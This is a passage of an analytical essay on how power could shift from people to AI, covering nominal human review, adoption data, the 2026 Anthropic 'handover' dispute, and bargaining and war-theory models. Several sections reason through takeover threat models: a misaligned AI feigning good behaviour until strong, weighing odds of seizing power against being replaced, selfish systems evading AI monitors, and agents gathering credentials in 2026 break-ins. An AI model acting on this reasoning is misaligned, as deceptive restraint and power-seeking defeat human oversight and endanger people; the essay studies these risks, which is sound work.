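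The reviewer could instead spend 12 minutes on each of 40 randomly chosen decisions. That would soon reveal a common fault, but after five years it would have a 97% chance of missing any particular disastrous decision. A second AI could check the first, but it would miss some errors too, as Anthropic's automated code reviewer did. The organisation could also limit the AI to what people can check, but it would lose most of the savings, and its rivals might not accept the same limit.

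People don't always lose power when they review an AI's decisions only nominally. Nobody checks every message a spam filter blocks, and this rarely matters because mistakes do little harm and the owner can switch the filter off. Nominal review matters more when mistakes are harmful or hard to see, as with medical treatment or welfare payments. A law can require a person to sign off on such decisions, but it can't easily ensure that the person reviews them carefully.

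### The case that adoption takes decades

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for a slow handover in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world but remained under human control. They argue that AI methods can improve quickly, but turning them into useful products takes longer, and reorganising work around those products takes decades. For example, factories gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers.

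Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in an independent study. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures like this lead hospitals and regulators to demand more evidence before trusting the next tool.

They also argue that power depends on access as well as intelligence, and that people can grant access gradually. They expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI what to do and supervising it.

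Competition can also reward caution. The self-driving car company Cruise expanded quickly, but California suspended its permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's owner later stopped funding its robotaxis, while its more cautious rival Waymo kept growing. This is a good counterexample to the insurer case when failures are visible and the company bears the losses, but a weaker one when the harm falls on other people or takes years to appear.

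In a follow-up guide in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that "normal" doesn't mean unimportant or predictable, and that releasing a product isn't the same as people adopting it. For example, nearly a year after ChatGPT's first reasoning model came out, fewer than 1% of free users used such a model on a given day. That share rose to 7% within days in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, which could switch to reasoning automatically. Adoption may be slow while people have to choose a new tool, then very fast once a supplier changes the default.

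Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed their disagreement with people who expect a fast takeoff. In November 2025, they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with the AI 2027 team, whose scenario has superintelligence arriving within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI should not yet make important decisions or control critical systems, and that AI able to do almost everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread soon. So their forecast that change will take decades depends partly on AI staying less capable than that.

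### What adoption data show

The share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI to produce goods or services rose from about 4% in autumn 2023 to nearly 10% in August 2025. The 2025 share is low for a technology that was already widely available, but it is more than double the share two years earlier. The figure doesn't distinguish a firm that lets AI act from one where an employee asks a chatbot for advice.

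Call centres are a useful test because chatbots can do much of their work and mistakes usually do little harm. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in October 2026 that call-centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its peak of December 2023, after more than a decade of growth. At that pace, about 2% a year, employment would take roughly 35 years to halve. In the Philippines, the industry association counted about 60,000 more workers in contact centres and related services in 2025. The end of the growth is a real change, but so far the decline looks more like the gradual shift Narayanan and Kapoor forecast than a sudden collapse.

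Other evidence on jobs is mixed. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in May that AI had eliminated fewer entry-level office jobs than he had expected. Meta had recently laid off nearly 8,000 employees, and companies including Coinbase and Shopify had linked job cuts to AI. But Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, said AI was becoming a convenient explanation for any layoff, and that companies may also cut staff to pay for AI.

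Software has changed much faster. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude had written more than 90% of Anthropic's codebase by September. An AI company is an extreme case because its staff understand the tools and can change how they work without asking a regulator.

Government use is harder to reconcile with a slow handover. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that US government and defence users have applied Claude to intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber-related work. In a March Fortune newsletter, Goldman (2026) described Claude as central to the US campaign in Iran. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, adoption should be especially slow in military planning, because the stakes are very high. Rivalry may have outweighed caution, and military secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to see mistakes. Still,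 people can use Claude for analysis and planning and make the final decision themselves, and these reports don't show how carefully anyone checked its work.

Employment is also an imperfect measure of delegation. One bank could keep all its loan officers while they approve whatever the AI recommends. Another could dismiss half of its officers and have the rest check every loan carefully. The first bank would have handed over more of its decisions, although nobody there lost a job.

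### The November 2026 dispute

In October 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that the AI industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. He said people in the industry accept this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball rejects the idea and argues that its believers overestimated how fast AI would displace people. But he also said that AI-run companies could prove him wrong if they began to beat human competitors.

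In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo describes a similar attitude in San Francisco. She quotes an employee of a large AI company who didn't want AI to rule humanity but saw no other option once superintelligence exists.

The dispute became public on November 25, when Mills reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. They argue that once AI is demonstrably better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which people should use if they prove safer than human drivers. Mills also cited Amodei's earlier remark that society will want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, though Amodei had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases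 even if they make worse decisions.

Leaders of rival companies had already spoken against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society, which he opposes, from AI that completes a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Amodei would accept some limits, such as on how independently AI builds the next AI systems. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different,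 and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him on this point. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

The leaders' public positions are similar. None of them says AI should govern, and all of their companies sell AI that takes over work. It is still unclear when doing a collection of tasks becomes governing. An AI system that decides every disability claim, under rules too complex for anyone else to apply, is effectively setting policy, even though each decision is a single task and nobody voted to put the system in charge.

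The comparison with self-driving cars also has limits. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued that people can reasonably follow an authority they don't understand if they can judge its record. People can judge a self-driving car's record by counting crashes, but it is much harder to tell whether an AI has run an economy well, because people disagree about what "well" means and can't see what would have happened otherwise. By contrast, Davidson argues that refusing to hand control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are selfish and often incompetent. That argument applies only if people can establish that the AI is aligned.

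On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. AI companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by how well a model predicts text, but don't say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

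Such limits could slow the growth of capability without slowing delegation. For example, a company could hand all its hiring decisions to a model far below the first limit. OpenAI's proposal is more relevant to nominal review where it ties the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do.

### Taking the work back

Delegation is easiest to reverse while people can still do the work, but they may lose skill quickly. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared only a few months before and after the introduction, and something else may have contributed to the drop. These doctors were still doing the procedure themselves, so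 people who hand over a whole job might lose more skill.

Lost staff are hard to replace, and rebuilding takes longer the more of them have left. Suppose an agency has 1,000 safety inspectors, stops hiring when AI takes over inspections, and loses 10% of those who remain each year. After five years it has about 590. If training takes three years and each inspector can train two recruits at a time, the agency can be back to full strength in three years. After 20 years it has only about 120 inspectors, and rebuilding takes about six years. If everyone has left, the agency has to start again from manuals and whatever retired inspectors remember.

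Even a full staff might not be enough to replace the AI. If the AI does ten times as many inspections as people used to, the original 1,000 inspectors could do only a tenth of the work. An economy that had come to rely on that many inspections could not return to human inspection without severe disruption.

Replacing one AI system with another is much easier, as long as other suppliers exist and the agency keeps control of its data. That protects the agency from a bad supplier, but it doesn't help if all the available systems share a fault or if nobody can tell which to trust. Rost points out that legislatures can safely delegate to bodies such as central banks because they can monitor those bodies, judge their performance and take the power back. If AI becomes far more capable than its overseers, these checks may fail together, because they all depend on people understanding what the AI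 is doing.

An agency can preserve its ability to take inspections back from AI by having people continue to do some of them. If it kept 200 inspectors in regular practice, it could train 400 more within three years and would have people able to check the AI's work in the meantime. The agency would have to pay those inspectors every year, even when the AI seemed to make them unnecessary.

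## When people lose their leverage over AI

People who can still do a job can threaten to take it back from AI, or refuse to do the parts that AI can't. That gives them leverage, which can disappear suddenly even if AI improves steadily.

Suppose making AI chips takes ten essential steps, and AI learns to do one more of them each year. After nine years, AI does nine of the steps, but the people who do the tenth can still stop production by walking out. They lose that leverage in the tenth year, even though AI progresses no faster that year than in the nine before it.

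### What AI would give up for people's help

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses bargaining theory to work out when AI would leave people at least as well off as they were before it existed. In the model, people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Three quantities matter most:

- **Independence, θ (theta),** is the fraction of its full productivity that AI keeps without people's help. At 0 it can produce nothing without them, and at 1 it doesn't need them.
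- **The cost people can impose, γ (gamma),** is the output AI would lose if bargaining failed and people did what damage they could. Mohseni measures it as a fraction of AI's potential output, which is what AI could produce with all the resources and full productivity.
- **The share people need, x_h,** is the part of the resources that makes them as well off as before AI. If AI makes resources s times as productive in human hands, people need 1/s of them.

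Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so people need only a quarter of them, which is more than the 10% it takes to keep human labour and infrastructure going. Suppose also that AI's potential output is 100 units, it doesn't care about people, and they can't damage it. If AI leaves people a quarter of the resources and gets their help, it produces 75 units. At an independence of 0.70, meaning it can produce 70% of its potential output without people, it would make only 70 units alone, so it gains from the deal. If its independence rises to 0.80, it can make 80 units alone and no longer gains from the deal.

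In general, AI gains at most 1 − θ of its potential output from people's help, so it will give up at most that share of the resources. Exchange can keep people as well off as before only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

where x̄ is the share that keeps human labour going. In the example the limit is 0.75. The last column of the table uses the welfare formula from Mohseni's own computations.

| Independence | AI's output alone | AI's output if it leaves people a quarter | Most it would leave people | People's welfare at that share, compared with before AI |
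|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | 75 | 50% | 137% |
| 0.70 | 70 | 75 | 30% | 111% |
| 0.80 | 80 | 75 | 20% | 87% |
| 0.95 | 95 | 75 | nothing | whatever they can keep without a deal |

People become worse off than before AI once its independence passes 0.75, but their welfare doesn't drop suddenly until 0.90. Just below 0.90, AI still gains by paying the 10% that keeps people working, which gives them about 52% of their pre-AI welfare. Just above it, AI pays nothing. If a breakdown in bargaining would take away 80% of people's pre-AI welfare, a tiny rise in independence lowers their welfare from 52% to 20% of its pre-AI level.

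The drop is so steep partly because people's help is all or nothing in the model. If AI could get half the help for half the payment, people would lose ground more gradually. But some real inputs are close to all or nothing, like the last step in making a chip.

### Why people may lose out before the threshold

Even when a deal could keep people as well off as they were before AI, they may not get it. Mohseni shows that an AI with enough bargaining power will pay people only enough to keep them working, or as much as they could keep without a deal, if that is more. Either amount can be less than they had before AI, even when AI depends on them completely.

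On one illustrative path, AI's bargaining power grows along with its independence, and people need a third of the resources. They become worse off than before once independence reaches about 0.34, although a better deal remains possible until 0.67. Mohseni also tried 16,384 combinations of values. In 62% of them, exchange could have kept people as well off as before, but bargaining produced that result in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and aren't probabilities.

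People also lose leverage when they compete with each other to help AI. If AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, the groups undercut each other until the winner gets no more than it would have had without a deal. The workers on the tenth step of chipmaking therefore have leverage only if they act together. Competition between AI systems for people's help can raise people's share, but not above 1 − θ.

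Leverage may therefore last much longer for a few people than for everyone else. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls the computing that AI depends on. This group stays as well off as before until independence reaches 0.92, even if AI doesn't care about anyone. At 0.50, the other 95% already need AI to care about them a good deal if they are to stay as well off. The groups differ because Mohseni assumes the 95% have less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict. Power could then pass to the people who control the computing well before it passed to AI.

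### When the threat of damage stops working

People who have nothing AI needs may still be able to harm it, for example by cutting its power supply or destroying data centres. Mohseni finds that once AI is fully independent of people, they can stay as well off as before only if the damage they can do, γ, is greater than x_h. In the example, that means damage worth more than a quarter of AI's potential output.

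Suppose people could do 5 units of damage to AI in a fight. If AI's potential output is 10 units, it would give up 2.5 by leaving people a quarter of the resources, which is less than it would lose by fighting. If its potential output is 40, it would give up 10, and would lose less by fighting. The two losses are equal at 20. If AI's potential output doubled every year, it would go from 10 to 40 in two years, and people would lose this leverage without having become any weaker. They would keep it only if the damage they could do grew as fast as AI's potential output.

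The two kinds of leverage add up. People need 1 − θ + γ to be greater than x_h, where θ is AI's independence and γ is the share of AI's potential output that people can destroy. At an independence of 0.90, they could still get their quarter if they could destroy 20% of that output. A relationship that rests only on threats differs from trade because AI would be better off without people and would have a reason to disarm them.

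### What Mohseni proves and what he assumes

The thresholds can be proved from the model, whatever AI's bargaining power is. So can the less obvious result that capability doesn't appear in the condition for exchange. An AI that became a thousand times as productive but stayed just as dependent on people would gain a thousand times as much from their help, and would still give up the same share to get it.

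The conclusion that people will lose their leverage depends on the assumption that AI becomes more independent of people as it becomes more capable. Mohseni also assumes that the damage people can do shrinks relative to what AI can produce. Independence might rise because AI may learn to do all human work and robots may take over the supply chain for computing. But AI can become more capable without becoming equally independent. In 2026, for example, it was far better at mathematics than at handling objects. People might also keep finding new tasks that AI needs them for. The model has a threshold, but its date is much less certain, because Cotra's and Lee's forecasts of when AI could supply itself are decades apart.

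The thresholds also assume that AI doesn't care about people. An AI that did care might leave them a good share even after they lost their leverage. Mohseni concludes that it would have to be almost perfectly aligned to do this, but only if its goals are insatiable, meaning that extra resources keep becoming more valuable to it as it grows more capable. If Bales is right in guessing that AI won't seek power insatiably, moderate care could be enough.

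AI systems' care for people could also disappear abruptly. Suppose caring systems leave people a quarter of their resources, while selfish ones keep everything but lose half if monitors catch them. If systems spread in proportion to what they keep, selfish ones take over once the chance of catching them falls below 50%. If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, and catch 90% of offenders when all the monitors are honest, selfish systems take over if they start above 44% of the population and die out if they start below it.

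### Trade under AI rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law could give AI a reason to keep the peace. Today a company may switch off or reprogram any AI whose goals it dislikes, so a misaligned AI has little to lose by attacking first. In their example, people and AI each get a payoff of 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer peace to attacking each other.

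A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damage. A court could, for example, enforce a deal in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. If each trade is worth 3 to each side and a successful attack is worth 5,000, then 1,667 trades are worth slightly more than an attack, so both sides do best by continuing to trade.

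This calculation leaves out discounting, the preference for getting things sooner. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed, but that is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade is worth 1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 300 in total. For extra trades to be enough, the discount would have to be below 0.06% per trade, which is plausible if trades happen every minute but not if they happen once a year. Some danger also remains even with trade, because a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking.

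The larger problem is that people must have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that comparative advantage could give them something. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she does better to hire a slower accountant for $300 and earn $500 in that time. An AI short of chips might hire people to maintain its servers and save its computing for more valuable work, even if it were better than people at everything, because people don't run on chips. But people need energy, so an AI short of energy would do better to let them starve.

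Mohseni answers that comparative advantage keeps independence below 1 but may not keep it low enough. If people's help adds only 3% to what AI can produce, AI will give up at most 3% of the resources for it. That share is enough only if AI has made resources more than 33 times as productive when people use them. This could happen, since technology that makes AI more independent may also reduce the resources needed to support each person. But people will still need some land, food and energy, however good the technology gets.

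Salib and Goldstein accept that giving AI systems rights won't protect people once human labour is worthless to AI or AI can reliably overpower humanity. They would also deny AI systems the right to copy or improve themselves, because either could upset the balance quickly. Their proposal is for the period when AI is strong enough to be dangerous but still gains from trade with humans. They describe legal change as slow and laborious, so a fast takeoff could end that period before legislatures act.

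### An AI that taxes people

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) argues that even an ASI that people can't punish might leave them much of what they make. In the paper's example, an ASI wants zinc, which people produce. If the ASI takes all of it, people have little reason to produce more. A patient ASI would therefore act like a ruler who taxes his subjects but leaves them enough to keep working.

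Suppose an ASI can either take 100 units from people this year and 10 each year after, or tax them 50 units every year. Under Thompson's formula, it will choose the tax if it values a unit next year at least 56% as much as a unit now. Thompson expects an ASI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, and warns that training AI to care only about the short term could backfire.

People have other protections in Thompson's model. If there are several ASIs, people can move to one that takes less. If an ASI has only one chance to take their output, people can produce just enough to live on until it pays them in advance. The worst outcome occurs only if the ASI is impatient and people can neither punish nor escape it.

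Thompson and Mohseni disagree less than they seem to, because Thompson asks whether people avoid catastrophe, while Mohseni asks whether they are as well off as before AI. Subjects of a rational autocrat may avoid catastrophe and still be worse off than before. Thompson even applies the same reasoning to slavery, where a patient owner would provide food and healthcare to keep people productive.

The argument also requires the ASI to want what people produce, which Thompson attributes to comparative advantage. Even a patient ASI may take everything if it expects to replace people soon. In the zinc example, if the ASI will be able to make its own zinc after two years, taking everything yields 110 units and taxing yields only 100. If it needs people for three years, taxing yields 150 units and taking everything yields 120. Faster progress towards independence therefore weakens people's protection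 even while the ASI still needs them.

Thompson separately considers a self-sufficient ASI, which would have little reason to steal from people but might harm them incidentally, for example through pollution. People might then pay it to stop, but it is unclear what they could offer a system that needs nothing from them.

### Would an independent AI have any reason to harm people?

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett (2024) argues that as people matter less to the economy, harming them becomes easier for AI but also less useful. For example, a modern state could easily defeat hunter-gatherers, but they rarely obstruct anyone's plans, so few people have a reason to try.

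People harm wild animals by clearing the forests they live in, even when the animals pose no threat, and AI might likewise harm people who pose no threat to it. Barnett expects AI to treat people better than people treat wild animals, for three reasons. People can negotiate and make agreements. AI systems may want a norm against harming the less capable, since newer systems will eventually surpass them. And people may enhance their own abilities enough to keep up.

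A commenter replied that AI systems that didn't care about people could all gain by agreeing to take what people own. Negotiation might not prevent this, because people would have to accept worse terms as they became weaker. The hunter-gatherer comparison can also support the commenter's view, since farmers and states took most of the land that hunter-gatherers once used.

Mohseni agrees with Barnett that people lose nothing if AI can get all it wants without touching what they have. They would be as well off as before AI, though they would no longer gain from it. But AI could make them worse off without starting a war, by outbidding them for land and energy. Barnett's reply is therefore strongest for AI with modest goals, or with plenty of resources that nobody else is using.

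### Taking from the weak first

An AI that wants what people have doesn't need to be stronger than everyone at the start. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) presents an economic model in which an AI begins with no power and must use resources to gain it. The AI must first take enough resources from weaker parties to gain the power to take from stronger ones.

A hypothetical example shows how suddenly this can go from failing to succeeding. In it, the AI can take from the weakest party without losing anything itself, perhaps by persuasion.

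| Party | Resources it holds | Cost of enough power to take them | Total the AI has taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Second | 20 | 8 | 30 |
| Third | 100 | 25 | 130 |
| Fourth | 400 | 100 | 530 |
| Strongest | 1,000 | 400 | 1,530 |

The AI can complete every step using what it has already taken. If the third step required 35 instead of 25, the AI would be stuck at 30. A modest improvement that lowered the requirement to 25 would then let it take everything. Protecting the weaker parties could therefore also protect the stronger ones. Gans's model excludes alliances, but in reality a strong state might defend a weak one or act against the AI before it grew.

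Gans also argues that an AI might not try to gain power, because it would have to build another AI that specialised in acquiring power, and that system might keep the power for itself. The first AI would face the same control problem that people do, so it would choose not to build the second. This argument holds only if an AI can't acquire power itself or build a successor that shares its goals. The 2026 break-ins are evidence against the first condition, because the agents gathered access and credentials without building a specialised AI.

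## How an expected shift changes what people, states and AI systems do

People who expect to lose their leverage over AI may act before it is gone. A government might shut down AI systems that have done nothing wrong, because it fears what they could do in five years. A state might attack a rival's data centres for the same reason. Expecting a shift in power can slow it down, speed it up or start a conflict over it.

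### The commitment problem

Wars destroy things, so two sides could usually do better by agreeing to split what they are fighting over. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1, each has an even chance of winning it, and a war would destroy 20% of the territory's value. Each can expect 0.4 from a war (0.5 × 0.8), so both would prefer any split that gives each more than 0.4.

In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon explained why rational states sometimes fight. They may disagree about who would win, since each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't and has reason to bluff. Or one of them may be unable to credibly promise to keep a deal. Robert Powell showed that this commitment problem can cause a war even when both sides know exactly how strong the other is. It typically arises when one side is getting stronger, because that side can demand better terms later.

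For example, suppose people and a group of AI systems have to divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. If they fight this year, the winner takes both prizes. People would win with probability 0.7, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, so people's expected payoff from fighting this year is 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3.

To keep the peace, the AI systems can offer people all of this year's prize plus a share of next year's. If people's chance of winning falls to 0.4 by next year, a fight would then be worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the AI systems. They won't accept less than that, so people can get at most 0.5 next year and 1.5 in total. That is more than the 1.3 people can expect from fighting now, so peace can hold. If people's chance falls to 0.1 instead, the AI systems won't accept less than 0.8, so people can get at most 1.2 in total and do better by fighting now.

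| People's chance of winning next year | Most they can get next year | Most they can get from peace | Value of fighting now | Can peace hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | Barely |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | No |

People lose power in every row, but they have a reason to fight only if their chance falls by more than 0.5.

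In the last row, both sides would prefer a deal that gave people 1.4 and the AI systems 0.6, since fighting gives them only 1.3 and 0.5. But the deal depends on the AI systems promising to leave people 0.4 next year. Nothing they say this year can make that promise believable, because next year they could insist on keeping at least 0.8.

The drop that people can tolerate also depends on how many future prizes are at stake. If ten more prizes followed this year's instead of one, a single lasting drop of more than 0.05 would make fighting the better choice, because winning now would secure all eleven.

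Greater losses from fighting have the opposite effect. If each side would lose 0.3 by fighting, peace could hold even if people's chance of winning fell to 0.1. People who relied on AI for food and electricity might therefore accept a shift of power to AI that they would once have fought to prevent.

### Goldstein on war between people and AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to AI systems that are roughly as powerful as people and have goals that conflict with human ones. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones wouldn't need to bargain. The AI systems wouldn't need their own state, because they could fight a civil war or a guerrilla campaign inside existing countries.

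Goldstein expects AI to keep getting stronger because companies will train it with more data and compute, and because AI will help to improve AI. Goldstein worries most that some abilities may appear suddenly as models grow. Fearon argued that rivals can often avoid war during a gradual shift by adjusting their terms as they go, but a sudden shift gives them no chance to do that. A fast shift also leaves the weaker side less time to find allies or build up its own strength. In 1981, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from making a sudden jump in power.

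Some deals would be hard to reach because the deals themselves would shift power. AI systems would be weaker in every later dispute if they agreed to an off-switch, and people would be weaker if they let AI systems improve themselves.

Goldstein therefore proposes capping how fast AI capabilities can grow and limiting AI's ability to improve AI. In the two-year example, a cap that kept people's chance of winning a war from falling by more than 0.3 a year would preserve the peace. But a regulator can't control that chance directly, so it would have to limit something measurable, such as training compute or test scores, and a small increase in either might still bring a sudden new ability. The cap would also have to be much tighter if people cared about many future years.

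Even with a cap, people and AI might disagree about who would win a war, because they have never fought one and nobody can convert a test score into a chance of victory. Some people may assume that AI will always be just an obedient tool and see no need to bargain with it.

A war between humans and AI might also be hard to limit. States sometimes spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose. But AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may be in human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AI a territory, such as Antarctica, so that the two sides would have a border to fight over.

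The theory may overstate how likely people are to start such a war, because it treats them as a single party. The companies and governments that could shut AI down also profit from it, and each would worry that the others would keep their own systems running. People might then fail to act even if acting together would be in their interest.

### Why a misaligned AI might wait or act early

An AI system that expects to become more powerful has a reason to behave well until it does. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) describe the same incentive for states. They write that an aggressive state would pretend to be restrained, wait until it had an overwhelming advantage and then break its promises. If an AI system can plan this far ahead, its good behaviour while it is weak is little evidence of what it would do later.

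Waiting is risky for an AI system that people may replace. Suppose a misaligned system would have a 5% chance of taking power if it tried now and a 60% chance in a year. If there is a 10% chance each month that its developer will replace or retrain it, it has a 28% chance of lasting the year, so waiting gives it about a 17% chance of success, which is still better than acting now. If the monthly risk is 25%, waiting gives it only about a 2% chance, and it does better by acting now.

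An AI system has less reason to rush to take power if it expects its successor to share its goals. It has more reason if a rival company is about to release a stronger AI with different goals, or if it thinks people are about to shut it down. It might also decide not to try, because an attempt with, say, a 5% chance of success would probably fail, and it may be able to get much of what it wants by cooperating.

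If a weak system acted early, it would probably fail and alert people to the danger, so developers who replaced their models often could get more warning than those who gave one system years to prepare. A slowdown could have a similar effect, because a system that no longer expected to get stronger would gain less by waiting.

### Could a lead of months be decisive?

States racing to build ASI face a commitment problem too, because whoever gets there first might gain a decisive strategic advantage and then ignore any earlier agreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

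*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. A country six months ahead normally has six months' worth of better technology. If its AI progress suddenly becomes ten times as fast, it will be five years' worth of progress ahead, at the old pace, by the time its rival speeds up too. The gap would shrink if the leader's progress levelled off before its rival's, so the leader might have only a short time to use its advantage.

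In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a decisive military advantage would require an extremely rapid jump in military capability and a way around nuclear deterrence. If military capability improved gradually, other states could keep up.

Rivals can copy, steal or independently discover the leader's technology. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. Models that anyone can download are already only months behind the best closed ones. But if the leader is progressing ten times as fast as today, a four-month lead amounts to more than three years of progress at today's pace. A country that steals a model also needs enough chips to run it.

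**Nuclear deterrence.** *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI might locate hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or improve missile defence enough to prevent retaliation. Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks states could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even ASI would struggle to overcome.

The attacker would need to be almost perfect. If a rival had 300 warheads and the attacker had a 99% chance of stopping each one, three would get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all would be only about 5%. This assumes that the chances are independent, but a flaw in the rival's command system might disable many warheads at once.

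In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney thinks that if only one country developed artificial superintelligence, it would be more than 50% likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A reader who had studied the question replied that the chance is below 10%, mainly because nuclear retaliation is hard to prevent.

Nuclear weapons also protect a country's survival better than its influence. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a lesser form of dominance, in which one state can subdue others in most disputes but cannot stop their missiles. Nuclear deterrence might not work against a misaligned AI that had copies in many countries, because nobody could threaten it without threatening those countries too.

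**Rival AI systems.** Several AI systems of similar strength might keep each other in check if they served different owners. Goldstein cites the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob can't coordinate. Goldstein suggests that people use AI systems with very different designs, which might be less able to act together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face all belonged to one company, so that incident is weak evidence about whether rival companies' systems would cooperate.

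Even if one country won the race, its people might not benefit. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI able to defeat foreign armies would also give whoever controlled it enormous power at home. If nobody controlled it, power would pass to the AI.

### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that states would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival dominate them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would start with spying and might then secretly corrupt its rival's training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the rival's data centres with cyberweapons, then with missiles. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

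They argue that this threat already exists, because data centres are easy targets. Building one underground would take three to five times as long, and spies could still get in. There are precedents for attacking a rival before it grows too strong. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

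To keep sabotage from turning into a wider war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear what they would attack and when, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals inspect them.

If the threat worked, it would discourage the fastest and most aggressive projects, which could also delay a shift of power to AI. But a state has to know when to act. Delaney notes that satellites can show how big a data centre is but not what software runs inside it. An intelligence explosion driven by software might need no new buildings. If a rival took three months to confirm that one had started, the leader could have made years' worth of progress.

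Sabotage may also only delay a rival, since a company can keep copies of its models elsewhere. And it might start the war it was meant to prevent. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state might take that risk if it thought a limited strike would erase its rival's lead without provoking a nuclear response.

### Demonstrating restraint

A leading state could instead try to reassure its rivals. Patell and Guest consider how the United States might show that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it could.

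Promises alone would achieve little, and spending money to show good intentions wouldn't help much either. An aggressive state would gain even more than a peaceful one from not being attacked early, so it would be willing to spend just as much. A state that breaks its word normally damages its reputation, but one that dominated the world might not care. Its intentions could also change when new leaders took office.

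Patell and Guest find two other approaches more promising in principle. A state could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its promise, though the assets would have to be worth more to it than domination. Or it could build AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries. Rivals would have to check that the systems would refuse, that their successors would too, and that there were no secret systems elsewhere, and nobody can yet do this reliably.

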